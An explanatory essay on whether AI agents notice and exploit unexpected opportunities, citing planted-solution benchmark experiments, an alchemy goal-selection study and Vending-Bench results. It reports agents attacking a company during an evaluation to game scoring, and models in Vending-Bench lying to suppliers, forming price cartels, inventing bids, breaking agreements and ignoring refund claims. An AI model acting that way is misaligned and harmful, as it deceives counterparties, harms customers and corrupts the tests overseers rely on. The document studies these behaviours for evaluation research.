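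According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and METR's investigators found that the attack was part of an effort to learn how to exploit the test's scoring.

### Solutions left in plain view

Other agents fail to take obvious opportunities. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In SWE-bench and in Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle emails, calendars and similar chores through simulated apps, a help page listed a command described as returning the complete solution to the task.

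The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort. An agent counts as having found the solution if the file or command appeared in its context, and as having used it if it then tried to open the file or run the command.

| Benchmark | Effort | Found the solution | Used it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Low | 63.0% | 11.1% | 31.0% |
| | Medium | 76.0% | 27.9% | 47.9% |
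| | High | 81.2% | 37.1% | 55.9% |
| SWE-bench | Low | 35.5% | 0.8% | 6.7% |
| | Medium | 91.1% | 5.3% | 30.6% |
| | High | 98.2% | 17.4% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | Low | 97.0% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| | Medium | 98.8% | 0.0% | 29.6% |
| | High | 97.5% | 0.5% | 43.1% |

The agent ignored the solution even when it needed help. At low effort on AppWorld, it saw the command in 97 per cent of runs, never used it, and failed in 96 per cent. Two other models, GLM-4.7 and Cohere's Command A Reasoning, also ignored most of the solutions they found on AppWorld and SWE-bench. On Terminal-Bench, the prompt even told agents to investigate every file they discovered. With a basic prompt, GPT-OSS-120B used the solution in only 23 per cent of runs at high effort.

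The agents might have left the solution unused because they suspected a trap or thought that using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning that followed each discovery in the runs where GPT-OSS-120B or GLM-4.7 didn't use the solution. They found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9 per cent of cases on any benchmark. On SWE-bench, more than 96 per cent of these runs never mentioned the solution. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a chain of thought can leave out real reasons, as the tests with planted hints showed.

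The effect of reminders is more convincing. GPT-OSS-120B's use of the solution rose from 37 to 53 per cent when the experimenters asked it, just after it came across the file, whether anything it had seen might be relevant. Use rose to 95 per cent when the task prompt told it to look for the file and run it. The agent was able and willing to use the solution, but often didn't consider it.

In one of the two agent programs tested, giving GPT-OSS-120B a file-editing tool raised its success on SWE-bench from 46.9 to 50.9 per cent but cut its use of the solution from 17.4 to 11.3 per cent. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editor falls back on a learned editing routine and looks around less. We would expect this from a trained disposition, and it is usually useful, since the editor did raise the success rate.

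More reasoning helped on Terminal-Bench without any change to the model's weights. In runs where GPT-OSS-120B found the solution, it used that solution 18 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort and 46 per cent at high effort. On AppWorld, more reasoning made almost no difference, perhaps because the agent never began to reason about the command.

### Why training might discourage looking around

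Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents learn to look for what they expect and ignore the rest because every result in their training examples fits the plan. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World* (2026) similarly attributes agents' poor knowledge of their surroundings to training that favours finishing a task in few steps. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents explore three environments for up to 100 steps without a task and counted how many important places, objects and states they discovered. It suggests that rewarding task completion makes agents behave more narrowly and explore less.

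These explanations are plausible, but the most direct test so far involves imitation, not reinforcement learning. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned some copies of Command A Reasoning on successful runs from AppWorld and others on successful runs from a broader set of terminal tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained copies completed 44.2 per cent of tasks in one attempt, against 34.5 per cent for the broadly trained copies. Over ten attempts, however, the broadly trained copies completed slightly more tasks, and they used the planted solution at least once on 41.5 per cent of tasks, against 26.9 per cent for the narrowly trained copies. Narrow training thus made the model's behaviour less varied, much as reinforcement learning did in the experiments on repeated attempts at maths problems. Three attempts to train agents to notice useful surprises failed.

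These findings conflict less with the evidence on exploits than they seem to. In several of the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the prompt described how the grader worked, so the model did not have to notice anything unexpected. When Engländer and colleagues put the solution into the task prompt, GPT-OSS-120B completed 76 per cent of Terminal-Bench tasks. These models responded well to opportunities that the prompt pointed out, but badly to ones they came across during the task. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have searched for opportunities, but it is a much stronger model than the ones Engländer and colleagues tested, and nobody has published its results with planted solutions.

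### Choosing which potion to make

An agent can also miss opportunities when it chooses its own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* describes an alchemy game with six potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player picks a potion and guesses its recipe, which consists of two or four ingredients in a particular order. A player who tries the combinations one by one will find an easy recipe within 12 guesses and a hard one within 24, so there is time to learn all six. Some recipes contain clues to others. After the last round, the player takes a surprise test on every potion.

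The 175 human players typically explored, learned several recipes and then practised them in turn. They guessed correctly in 40 per cent of rounds and scored 64 per cent in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the rounds, but their scores dropped sharply in the test because they had kept making potions they already knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, scoring nearly perfectly on the potions it had been able to practise.

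The researchers ran GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, so a lack of deliberation might explain its repetition. When they prompted three of the models to think through each choice, all three guessed correctly more often, and the drop in the test became somewhat smaller for GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B. But GPT-5 still chose potions in much the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated itself less and moved through the potions in a regular cycle.

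Repeating a known recipe may be a choice rather than a habit. Nobody had told the players about the test, and a player who only wants to succeed in every round should make the same easy potion each time. The study shows that most of the models had little tendency to learn things nobody had asked them to learn. Experimenters could check whether the repetition was a choice by announcing the test at the start. A model that was repeating the potion for easy successes should then begin to explore.

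### A year of selling snacks

Models look far less passive when given an explicit goal and a blunt instruction. In Vending-Bench, a simulation from Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine business for a year. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the prompt includes the instruction "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of $8,017. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2.

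Later models tended to earn more and behave worse, but Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it made less money than its predecessors, took part in fewer price cartels, and showed no sign of the deception and power-seeking seen in earlier models. That behaviour returned in Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model falsely told a supplier that a rival had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 then reached a record average of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with other agents and ignoring complaints that called for refunds. The benchmark has more than one version, so the sums may not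 be comparable.

These actions serve the stated goal. Fable 5's plan for its competitor also included both a tactic and a prediction of how dependence would lead to control over prices. But inventing a rival bid is an old negotiating tactic, and any model will have examples of it in its training data. The instruction to do whatever it takes also gives the agent some licence, especially if it treats the business as a game. Opus 4.8's restraint suggests that the goal alone does not produce the opportunism, and that training affects which methods a model will consider.

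A small change could make Vending-Bench a good test of explicit goals. Halfway through the year, the owner would announce that only customer satisfaction now counts. An agent that had lied to suppliers for profit should then have less reason to lie, and one that had ignored refund requests should start paying them the same day. If the behavior continued, it would look more like a learned way of playing a ruthless trader.

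### Which cases get published

Most of the striking cases come to light because someone reads an odd transcript. Claude Opus 4.5's loophole made a good story and caused a failed test. If the model had refused to change the flight, the grader would have marked its answer correct, and no one would have had reason to report that it had missed a loophole. Missed opportunities usually look like ordinary successes or failures, so collections of incidents contain almost none.

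Better investigation of incidents would solve only part of this problem. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine how an agent's reasoning developed during an incident and whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the behaviour. That would help establish whether an exploit was new, but it would still start from cases in which an agent did something, so the record can overstate how alert agents are. The record also leaves out undetected exploits and can therefore understate how often agents exploit their tests.

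To estimate how often agents take unexpected shortcuts, researchers need experiments in which they planted every shortcut themselves and so know about all of them. GPT-OSS-120B at high effort encountered the AppWorld command in 97.5 per cent of runs and used it in 0.5 per cent. At those rates, 10,000 runs would produce about 50 transcripts in which the agent used the shortcut and about 9,700 in which it encountered the shortcut but did not use it. An article that described only the 50 could make the behaviour look common.
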